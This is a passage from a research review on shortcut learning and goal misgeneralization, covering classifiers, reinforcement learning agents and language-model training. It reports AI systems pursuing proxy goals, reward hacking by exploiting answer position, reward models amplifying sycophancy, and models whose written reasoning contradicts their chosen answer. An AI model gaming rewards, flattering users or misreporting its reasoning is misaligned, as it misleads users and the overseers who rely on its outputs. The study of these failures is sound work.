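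MultiNLI is a better test of that. When BERT had only been pretrained, a new last layer scored 37.4% on its worst group, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. After BERT was also trained on MultiNLI in the ordinary way, a new last layer scored 73.8%. BERT therefore learned a good deal about the intended feature from data that contained a shortcut. But when Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI from random weights, a new last layer scored only 45.4%. Another last layer, trained to detect the shortcut, a negation word in the second sentence, reached 94.9% accuracy in its worst group. Without pretraining, the network represented the intended feature poorly, even though it represented the shortcut well.

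Izmailov and colleagues also compared ordinary training with methods designed to prevent shortcuts. The best known, group DRO, uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds it scored 90.7% on the worst group, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, group DRO scored 89.9% and ordinary training 91.1%. On the other tasks too, none of the methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer. Group DRO seems to have improved how the networks weighted their features, with little effect on the features themselves.

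### How perfect the correlation is

Shah and colleagues found that networks can ignore a harder feature completely, which may seem to conflict with these results. Kirichenko and colleagues revisited that case by training small networks from scratch on pictures with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label and showed one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks got 0% of the worst group right in all three versions, as Shah and colleagues would predict.

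A new last layer still recovered the digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but failed on the vehicles, the hardest feature. When 1% of the training pictures had mismatched halves, a new last layer did almost as well on all three as a network trained on the bottom halves alone, so those few exceptions were enough for the networks to learn even the vehicles.

A control experiment weakens part of this result. The researchers trained networks on only the top halves of the pictures, which lack the harder feature, and then fitted a last layer to the full pictures. These networks scored 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. When the correlation was perfect, networks trained on the full pictures clearly beat these scores only on the digits, where they reached 99%. The new last layer may therefore classify clothes using general-purpose detectors of edges and strokes,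 rather than anything the network learned about coats and dresses.

In a further experiment with coloured digits, the representation and its use both declined as the shortcut became more reliable. The experiment used five classes, each with its own colour, and the network again had no pretraining.

| Digits in the colour of their class | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, new last layer |
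|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation, the network scored 94.5%. As the share of matching colours rose from 80% to 95%, the original network's score fell by 44 points, but its score with a new last layer fell by only two, so almost all of the loss came from how the network used its features. The representation deteriorated substantially only when exceptions became very rare or disappeared, and even then it supported far better answers than the network gave.

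LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that last-layer retraining depends on the network learning both features, an assumption that has lacked a theoretical justification. Their results for the XOR model suggest when it holds. If the training data contain almost no exceptions to the shortcut, the network would learn little about XOR that a new last layer could use. With more exceptions, the new layer could give more weight to the units that compute XOR.

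### When a new last layer is not enough

The small dataset used for retraining has to break the correlation. Earlier work had reported that a new last layer helped even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original data, which would have largely removed the need for balanced data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) traced such gains mainly to better-balanced groups. For example, some versions of the method give each class equal weight, which also makes the groups more equal. When the groups had the same proportions as in training, the new last layer did no better than the old one.

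This result helps to explain why networks put so much weight on the shortcut. A fresh last layer that starts with both features available still relies on the background if it learns from the same kind of data. The mistake therefore doesn't require the last layer to have settled on the background early in training, before the network had a good representation of birds, and then never adjusted. Even a network that represents the intended feature well will rely on it only if something in training, such as the data, favours it.

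When retraining the last layer on balanced data fails, the intended feature may still be present in an earlier layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained new classifiers on each layer of various frozen networks. For ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last layer by 16.8 percentage points on coloured digits and by 6.3 on the worst group of a version of CelebA with several shortcuts. On pictures with added noise or blur, vision transformers gained about one point or nothing. In ResNets at least, later layers can discard information that earlier layers hold in a usable form, or make it harder to extract, so a failed test at the last layer can't establish that the network lacks the feature.

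Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining the last layer of the same models worked on one dataset but not on another. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not improve its score on HANS. They attribute the failure to syntactic patterns spread across the three classes, which a new last layer can't reweight. The most effective method, which changed the whole network, raised BERT's HANS score to 65%. BERT probably did not represent the grammatical relations that HANS tests in a form its last layer could use.

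Texture and shape are an intermediate case. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, its shape bias rose from 21% to 34%. Training the entire network on the same images gives a shape bias of 81%. Reweighting existing features therefore accounts for a modest part of the difference, and the rest requires changes deeper in the network.

### Crude concept or crude use

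"Crude use of a good concept" fits the evidence better when the network is pretrained and the shortcut has exceptions. This covers toxic comments and most of the realistic image tasks that researchers have tested this way. "Crude concept" fits networks that start from random weights and learn from a nearly perfect correlation, when the intended feature is also much harder to extract than the shortcut. It also fits BERT on HANS, despite its pretraining, because BERT used the shortcut in place of grammatical knowledge it had not acquired in a usable form. The chest X-ray result is harder to classify. A new last layer barely helped, but the data contained no healthy patients with a drain, so the researchers could not build a balanced set to test the network properly.

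Architecture seems to matter less than pretraining and exceptions. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA and found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Within both types, the models with the highest average accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining, so the more accurate models represented the intended feature better.

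But they didn't always use it better. On CelebA, no model scored above 51% on its worst group with its original last layer, while the best score with a new one was 92.2%. The gap was smaller for stronger models on MultiNLI, where DeBERTa-Large scored 81.2% before retraining and 84.8% after, compared with 66.1% and 73.8% for BERT. RoBERTa's extra pretraining gave it a much better HANS score than BERT's, but on toxic comments it scored three points lower than BERT until it received a new last layer. A network that has learned better concepts therefore won't necessarily base its output on them, which is also a reason for caution about what a trained agent would pursue.

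There is some evidence that models that write their answers can fail to use what they know. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. Gender was irrelevant to all the diagnoses, but changing a single gender word changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. They then used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into scores for the possible answers, as if that layer were the last. In many documents, the preference for one answer grew steadily from the early layers to the late ones. When the model's written answer for one of these documents was wrong, the layers had usually favoured the right answer.

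Sakib and colleagues strengthened the preference in such cases and opposed it where it stayed flat. This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The gender word affected 38.0% of hypertension diagnoses, down from 53.5%. Only some of these corrections suggest that the model had the right answer but did not give it, because opposing a flat preference assumes that the layers themselves are wrong. In documents where the early and late layers disagreed, correct and incorrect predictions looked alike, so the method had nothing to recover and left the answers unchanged.

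## Proxy goals in reinforcement learning agents

Most of the systems described so far assign a label to an input, so a shortcut causes individual wrong answers. A reinforcement learning agent takes a sequence of actions, and one that has learned a shortcut may get past every obstacle as skilfully as before but end up in the wrong place. This is called goal misgeneralization if the agent's reward in training was correct.

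### Incompetence, wrong rewards and wrong goals

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that can fail in two different ways. It moves through a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes each episode. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far below a policy of random moves. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, and it is also more harmful, since an agent that is stuck loses little.

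Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking in how well the agent scores on its training reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

The definitions differ on whether the system must be capable of the intended task in the new environment. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and receive low reward there, though they never formally define "low", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. Shah and colleagues also require capability, meaning that a little further tuning would make the system do the task well. Suppose an agent can recognise a coin only when it is next to a wall. It has misgeneralized its goal under the first definition, but under the second only if brief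 retraining would get it to collect coins elsewhere. The same question came up with classifiers, which could either lack the intended feature or have it without using it.

### When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. They assume that the mouse is after the cheese, work out what a mouse with that goal would do at each level of skill, and keep the skill level that best predicts its moves. The measure is how much better this prediction is than a coin toss. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it is

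0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random gets zero.

The measure does not depend on how the mouse produces its moves. A mouse that follows a two-line rule, "left if the cheese is left, right if it is right", scores the same 0.69 as one that pictures the cheese and plans a route. No such measure can distinguish between two goals that predict the same behaviour, a situation that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity.

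To distinguish goals from rules, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path through a 20 × 20 grid. The first is that the path comes from an agent heading for some square, with occasional random moves. The second is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that responds only to what is directly in front of it. They tested this on paths that imitate different failures. The probability that the path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that lead efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wander at random until they happen on a memorised route.

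The test can distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence, at least in a small grid. But the researchers scripted these paths, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They had to judge their trained agents from behaviour alone. The result also depends on which rules count as devices, and a richer set of rules could imitate more of what an agent does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal mechanisms.

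A practical compromise is to measure how much of its ability a system uses on a task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores performance from 0, for random behaviour, to 1, for full use of the system's capabilities. A weak agent that uses all its ability on the task can therefore score higher than a capable agent that is pursuing something else. In the experiments below, "goal" has this behavioural sense unless stated otherwise.

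### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. A coin is the only source of reward. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it but still dealt competently with the obstacles.

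The agents still picked up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding enemies and not getting stuck. Shah and colleagues found in their own replication that making the coin invisible barely changed their agent's reward, which is good evidence that its actions hardly depended on the coin.

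Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000. The agents then went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins everywhere else.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal after training. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward there, and an algorithm proposed two reward functions that fitted the original training, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm belongs to the company that ran the experiment, so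 outsiders can't easily check how it finds the two candidates. Still, the experiment shows that training may lack only a little information about the intended goal, since one choice between two pictures resolved an ambiguity that 100,000 levels had left open.

### Two proxies in one network

The CoinRun agent has a shared image-processing network with two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to determine which actions to reinforce.

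Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned a proxy, but its proxy was being at the end wall, whereas the actor's was moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

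The same reward and shared image features had thus produced different proxies in the actor and the critic, so correcting the critic would not guarantee that the actor's proxy changed too. An agent trying to reach the end of the level would have stopped or turned back at the permeable wall, but this one behaved as if it had learned a direction. "Move right and avoid what kills you" is close to a decision rule, so the best-known case of goal misgeneralization is weak evidence that agents represent wrong goals and plan towards them. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they don't demonstrate any such internal search.

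### Corners, keys and questions

The maze experiments are harder to explain by a learned direction of movement. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese after training, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Every maze was different, so the agent could not have reached the corner by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Widening the area in which the cheese could appear during training helped only gradually, and the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Unlike the proxy in the coin experiment, this one persisted despite a good deal of contrary evidence.

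In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck and collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed its inventory. The proxy goal, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal of opening chests, and the agent kept pursuing it when it needed no more keys. Keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent picked up keys more often than it opened chests.

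Goal misgeneralization can also occur without visual input or reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before it gave the answer. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had answered that question. The prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known, but the ten examples were also consistent with always asking at least one question first.

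Nobody changed Gopher's parameters in this experiment, so the "training" was just ten examples in a prompt. Calling Gopher's habit of asking a question first a goal is also a stretch, since copying the format of the examples would explain it equally well. The case meets Shah and colleagues' criteria because the model could still do arithmetic and performed near-perfectly on some task other than the intended one. The maze agents are a more convincing example because they had to find a different route each time.

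### Is the simplest goal the likeliest?

A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that training selects the simplest goal that earns the reward. For example, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". A simpler goal should require fewer of the network's parameters to have particular values, so more settings of the network would produce it, and training would be more likely to arrive at one of them. This resembles the argument that random parameters tend to produce simple functions, but the post offers it as a guess and reports no experiments. A reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

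One of the post's own examples fits only loosely. In a game from Shah and colleagues, the agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. The simple goal would be to always favour shields over apples, and the intended goal would be to favour them only while monsters remain. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, behaved somewhere in between, still collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include times without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

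Training many agents on the same ambiguous task is a better test of what determines which goal an agent learns. Two studies have done this with colour and shape.

### A preference for colour that was mostly something else

The first result of this kind came from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials in which the red line didn't block its way. It seemed to have learned to seek yellow things.

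Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, the line disappears in about half of the levels they sampled, while the gem disappears in only 20%. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, which also cut the time to train one agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. This let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes.

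The researchers measured competence and preference separately. They used the number of steps an agent took to reach an object to judge whether it was still competent, since a trained agent took about 4 steps and a random one about 96. They measured preference as the share of trials in which the agent reached a given object first. Agents stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference.

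Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose the line. If they had learned to seek yellow, changing the line from red to green shouldn't have affected their choice.

The likely explanation is the format of the images. A network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses. Suppose an agent relies on the green grid, in a maze with a black background. If the maze contains a red line and a yellow gem, the agent can detect only the gem, because the red line has no green, and it goes to the gem. If the line is green and the gem is yellow, the agent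 can detect both and may choose by shape. An observer would conclude that the agent prefers colour in the first test and shape in the second, though it uses the same grid in both.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered each agent a red line and a green line to see which grid it relied on. The agents split roughly evenly. An agent's preference between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but another result contradicts the explanation. Agents trained on a red line against black could use only the red grid, so the researchers expected them to generalise as intended. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, however, these agents split about evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why.

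The task, reward and training method were the same for every agent, so the random seed determined which goal an agent appeared to have. This is underspecification in an agent's preferences. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained ten agents would probably never see such a case.

### Goals that outlast their training

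In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's preferences can be predicted from its training history. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and 96 more trained on one goal and then on a second. The researchers then tested all 108 agents on every pair of 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape the agent had never encountered. For each of the 276 pairs, they recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 mazes.

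Training didn't require the agents to choose sensibly between unfamiliar objects, but their choices were largely consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favoured object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of about 300 agents, many of which had also trained with a distracting second object in the maze. We would expect a consistent ranking from an agent with goals, but also from a detector that simply responds more strongly to some objects than to others, so the ranking can't establish that the agent represents a goal.

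Earlier training clearly affected the agents' later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it little preference for the new one. For example, when an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, mostly its preference for red grew, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

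Their model, called latent policy gradients, explains these effects with a few numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Each colour and each shape has a value, and the value v of an object is the sum of the two. The probability that the agent goes to its goal object, when the alternative is to reach nothing, is

e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model then simulates training. Reward raises v, while a second term, which represents the agents' imperfect performance, limits the rise, so v settles at a fixed level. With the researchers' fitted settings, this level is about 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 81%. Each stage of training raises the goal's value only from its current level to 1.43, and the colour and the shape share that increase in proportion to how readily the network learns them. The fitted learning strengths are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue,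 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black.

A red diamond starts at zero and has to gain 1.43. Red gets 4.5 / (4.5 + 3.5) of this, or about 0.8, and diamond gets 0.6. If a red cross comes next, its value is already 0.8 because it is red, so red and cross share only the remaining 0.6. The table gives the results for four training histories. It leaves out the full model's slightly negative starting value and the tendency of training on one feature to change the value of others.

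| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The value of diamond persists in the third row because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The reward depends on reaching the red cross, and the maze has no diamonds, so valuing them doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

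The full model has 57 parameters, fitted once for all the agents, and predicts preferences from the training history alone. Its average error was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for random guessing and 0.12 for the lowest error possible for any model with additive values. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 0.20. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order effects are real but small overall. The model also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training when it was fitted only to agents with one, though less accurately.

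This is some of the best evidence so far that proxy goals can be predicted, but it comes from one small network design in one kind of maze, with goals that divide neatly into a colour and a shape. For systems trained in several stages, such as large language models, the more important finding is that early goals persist, because later training can meet its own objective and still leave an earlier proxy in place.

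### Colour against shape

Brown and Young found that shape generally outweighed colour, whereas most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seemed at first to go by colour. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

The colours are not comparable, because yellow occupies two of the three grids (red, green and blue) and red occupies only one. A red line therefore lacks half of what made the yellow line detectable, and an agent may be unable to detect it at all. Brown and Young use red and blue, which occupy one grid each. Their mazes have black walls, so the floor must be another colour. If the floor is white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as a dark cross in the green grid, and an agent that used this grid would follow the shape whatever its colour.

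Shapes also differ in how strongly agents prefer them. In Brown and Young's fitted model, cross, plus and ring are all stronger than any colour, but diamond is weaker than red or blue. Their agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. If they had used only diamonds, they might have reported a preference for colour. Object size matters too. In Langosco and colleagues' original maze, objects often shrank to between one and four pixels, which left hardly any shape to learn, while Brown and Young drew each object on a 16 × 16 pixel square.

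Chance could also play a part, because Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. Their average for crosses among agents with a single stage of training therefore comes from just three agents, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much three agents can differ because of their seeds alone. The overall strength of crosses is unlikely to be due to chance, given the pattern across the larger set of agents, but smaller differences could be.

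Both results make sense if agents, like classifiers, tend to follow whichever feature they can most easily extract from the image. How easily they can extract colour or shape depends on the particular colours, shapes, background and resolution. Neither study supports a general rule that reinforcement learning favours one or the other.

### When rare counterexamples are not enough

The coin experiment suggests including a few situations in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines when this remedy fails. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the intended goal. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all levels, so distinguishing levels have less influence when they are rarer.

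Suppose that the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1 and that 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it could produce this agent. The paper proves more generally that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short, some agent within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. The theorem doesn't show how likely this outcome is, because it doesn't model the inductive bias.

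The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most any agent could get there. An adversary picks the mix of levels on which the current agent has the highest regret, and the agent trains on that mix. In the example, the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels, where the regret of the proxy-following agent could be as high as 1 instead of 0.01. The paper proves that if training comes within some margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will be within the same margin of the best possible reward on any mix of levels, however rare those levels were originally.

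In experiments with three maze games, agents given ordinary training followed the proxy until levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the total in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in the coin game is therefore not a general threshold. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower percentages.

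Regret is hard to estimate in practice. One method assumes that the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level is the highest possible. In the game with keys and chests, the distinguishing levels contained few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward there by chance. Its estimated regret was therefore small, the adversary rarely chose those levels, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the highest possible reward exactly, the most flexible adversary prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

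An adversary that can only select or slightly alter existing levels fails when there are no distinguishing levels, but one that could create them by editing other levels still succeeded. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds. These levels are rare and unusual situations, where designers are more likely to have specified the reward wrongly. If they have, an agent that trains heavily on these levels would learn from the mistake.

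## Cheap correlates in language model training

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage scores the model on something slightly different from what they want. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program scores the answers, for example by running tests on code.

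A language model can rely on different correlates at each stage of training. In pretraining, common word sequences help it predict the next token. When a reward model scores its responses, length and agreement with the user can raise the score. On checkable tasks, it can earn reward by learning where the right answer usually appears, or by passing the tests without doing the task.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined over a thousand snapshots of language models during pretraining. Three simple statistics explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. The models fitted the frequencies of single words first and those of longer sequences later, much as other networks learn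 simple functions first. This doesn't show that the models use only these statistics, because a model that understood a sentence perfectly would also expect common continuations.

Varied data can favour the intended rule even when a shortcut is available. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models had to learn abstract rules from sequences in which particular tokens could also be tied to particular roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and complete ties, the models failed a test that reversed the roles. With larger vocabularies, they passed no matter how strong the ties were. The compression account suggests this is because a list of associations grows with the vocabulary, while the rule stays the same length.

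### What reward models reward

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard method, the probability that the first of two answers wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

and training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. This gives the same logistic loss as in gradient starvation, with the difference between the scores as the margin. If longer answers usually win, learning to measure length can therefore starve harder features, such as whether an answer is true.

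*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that the scores rose strongly with length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this was still true of five reward models, including one at the top of a standard leaderboard. For each school maths problem in a set, the researchers took a right answer and a wrong answer, each about 180 words long, and had a language model expand the right one to about 480 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

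None of the five did. The oldest, built on a network called DeBERTa, couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they were similar in length, but usually chose the right answer when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one, and starting a right answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

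Fein and colleagues could correct some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over long answers and over short ones, took the direction p between the two averages, and removed it from the activity h:

h − (p · h) p

This reduced biases related to length, hesitation and answer order, but it didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth. The network seems to represent length along nearly a single direction, while agreement is mixed up with other properties of an answer.

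Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which a language model trained to exploit only a reward model's bias toward length, or only its bias toward agreement, gave longer answers and agreed more in both cases. It also notes that longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information, so part of the correlation isn't a shortcut, as was true of fur and dog breeds.

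*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. It sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the average scores the reward models gave them. Agreement scored higher on a significant portion of the questions, so training on those scores would teach a language model to reinforce the user's mistake.

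The reward model may only be reproducing a fault in its data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward with a separate weight for each named behaviour to choices made by Google's Gemma model. Gemma was following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. When the comparisons themselves favour agreement, the reward is wrong, and a language model that learns to agree is reward hacking. This kind of labelling error is predictable, and more data makes it worse. But none of these measurements shows that a model has learned a goal. A reward model only outputs a score, and a language model could learn to produce agreeable text without pursuing anyone's approval.

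### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model version of the game in which the coin is always at the end of the level. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. Some models trained on these questions with the right answer shuffled among the options, and others with the right answer always at A. The reward was always correct, but when the answer was always at A, choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problem. The ten models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

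On 135 new problems with shuffled options, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 67% after shuffled training and 26% after biased training, about what guessing would score (25%). After biased training, it answered A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% and 31%, respectively. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy after biased training, even though no example in that training data contradicted the shortcut. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B is larger than some of the models that kept most of their accuracy.

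The models that collapsed could sometimes still do the maths. On a question about how much more one juice box cost than another, a biased model worked out the prices as $11 and $9 and the difference as $2, which was option D, but then answered A. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. The table shows how often the written reasoning ended in the right number while the chosen option was wrong. The last column gives the rate after 200 further training steps on shuffled questions.

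| Model | Shuffled training | Answer always at A | After further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 1.2% |

The true rates are uncertain. When another language model judged the reasoning, the figure for the biased Qwen2.5 3B was 66% instead of 19%. The order of training may also have contributed to the split. The models were trained first to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. A susceptible model could therefore have learned to answer A before it had any reasoning to draw on.

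Clean training repaired some models but not others, and the repair was less complete outside maths. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the three biased runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time. After clean training, two of them still chose it about 84% of the time. An engineer who tested only the maths could wrongly conclude that a model had recovered.

The most alarming result is also the clearest case of a biased output. Asked to choose between earning money by killing people (A) and by honest work (B), the biased Qwen2.5 1.5B chose killing in 84% of samples, and in 70% even after clean training. When the researchers swapped the two options, it never chose killing. A model with a violent goal would have chosen killing in either position. This model had learned to favor the letter A, which is even less like a goal than the coin agent's habit of running to the right.

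### Keys without doors

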